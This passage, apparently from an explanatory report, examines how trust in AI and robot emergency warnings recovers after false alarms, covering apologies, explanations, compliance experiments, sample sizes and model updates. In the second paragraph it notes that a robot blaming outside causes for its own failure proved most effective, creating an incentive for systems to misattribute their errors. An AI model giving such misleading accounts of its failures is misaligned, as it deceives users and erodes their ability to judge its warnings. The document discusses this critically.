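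*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that trust falls more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than after simpler attempts to repair trust. A warning system should therefore never promise that a false alarm won't happen again. At the strict setting in the 10,000-case example, 71% of warnings are false, so the next warning would probably break that promise.

Denying the error can be worse than saying nothing, according to the same review. But *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation experiment in which the most effective explanation attributed the robot's failure to outside causes. That gives developers an incentive to blame a bad sensor or an unclear message even when the model was at fault. Users who discovered this would have reason to doubt the system's honesty as well as its competence, and the least effective explanation in the experiment blamed the robot's integrity.

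An adviser's error may affect trust more than who corrects it. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), an AI system corrected an adviser's mistakes for some participants, but the type of AI intervention made no significant difference to how much trust the adviser lost. This suggests that a hospital or company can't assume an AI checker will protect the reputation of the person whose errors it catches.

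What people want after an error also depends on the kind of error. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared kinds of chatbot apology. When the chatbot had made something up, about 18% of participants' responses expressed a loss of trust and 20% made trust conditional on how the AI performed in future. For ordinary factual errors, the figures were 9% and 12%. People's preference for one apology over another doesn't show that they would follow the chatbot's next warning.

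Most of these results concern trust ratings or preferences. *When Robots Say No* describes the closest evidence on compliance, a simulated emergency in which people decided whether to follow a robot out of a building. Fewer people followed it when the attempt to repair trust came after the robot's error than during the error. The comparison shows that timing can affect behavior, but not that compliance returned to its level before the error. In the road-salting experiment, showing students the probability raised compliance, but they saw it from the start, so it prevented some of the damage rather than repairing it.

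Some remedies for lost trust have more support than others. Visible improvement has restored trust ratings, while apologies and explanations have sometimes raised them. A well-timed message has changed how many people followed a robot. None of these findings shows that people who had stopped obeying an AI system's emergency warnings began obeying them again.

A large chatbot company could test this directly. After confirmed false alarms, it could randomly give some users a plain correction and others a correction that includes the reasons and the odds, then compare how many in each group follow their next warning. It would need nearly 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 50% to 60%. If only one user in 20 got another warning during the study, it would have to start with nearly 8,000 in each group.

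### What is different about AI warnings

No study has measured how trust in a chatbot's emergency warnings changes over years of use, so the following points are inferences from evidence on other warnings and from how companies release AI models.

One model can advise millions of people, so one flaw can produce the same wrong warning in thousands of conversations. Doctors also make mistakes, but they don't all start making the same one at once. An update that raised the false alarm rate from 10% to 11% would add about 10,000 false warnings per million messages.

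Releasing an update to a few users first would catch that problem but could easily miss a more dangerous one, a rise in missed emergencies. In 10,000 messages, the extra percentage point would add about 100 false warnings to the usual 1,000, which is about three times the typical random variation. But those messages would contain only about ten emergencies. If the share missed doubled from 5.5% to 11%, the expected number of misses would rise from about 0.6 to 1.1, which is too small a change to notice. The developer therefore has to check for new misses before release, using a large set of test emergencies.

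Because each user sees few warnings, a chatbot can rarely win back trust by being right. With a precision of 0.9%, someone who received five warnings would have only about a 5% chance that any were right. Users' trust may therefore depend more on what they hear about the warnings than on their own experience.

People may hear about only a single striking error. A screenshot of a chatbot telling someone with hiccups to go to the emergency room could reach far more people than receive a warning, while a correct warning usually stays private. A company can respond by publishing how many warnings its system gives, how many it has followed up, and how many of those were right. That would be more informative than an apology for one case, but it would also reveal a low precision that the company might prefer to hide.

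When a model is updated under the same product name, users may judge its warnings by the old model's record. They may obey a worse model because they trusted the last one, or ignore a better model because they had given up on the last one. Since visible improvement can raise trust above its starting level, announcing an "improved" model could make people more likely to obey its warnings before anyone knows whether those warnings are better.

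Carnation's dam siren shows how an attempt to repair trust can fail. According to Nautilus, the head of the utility admitted that it had failed the town, and the utility installed a new warning system. It upgraded the new sirens after residents complained that they were too quiet, but in late March the town had its eighth false alarm. Before an AI company announces that it has fixed its warnings, it should run the old and new models on the same unseen cases and publish the misses and false alarms for both.
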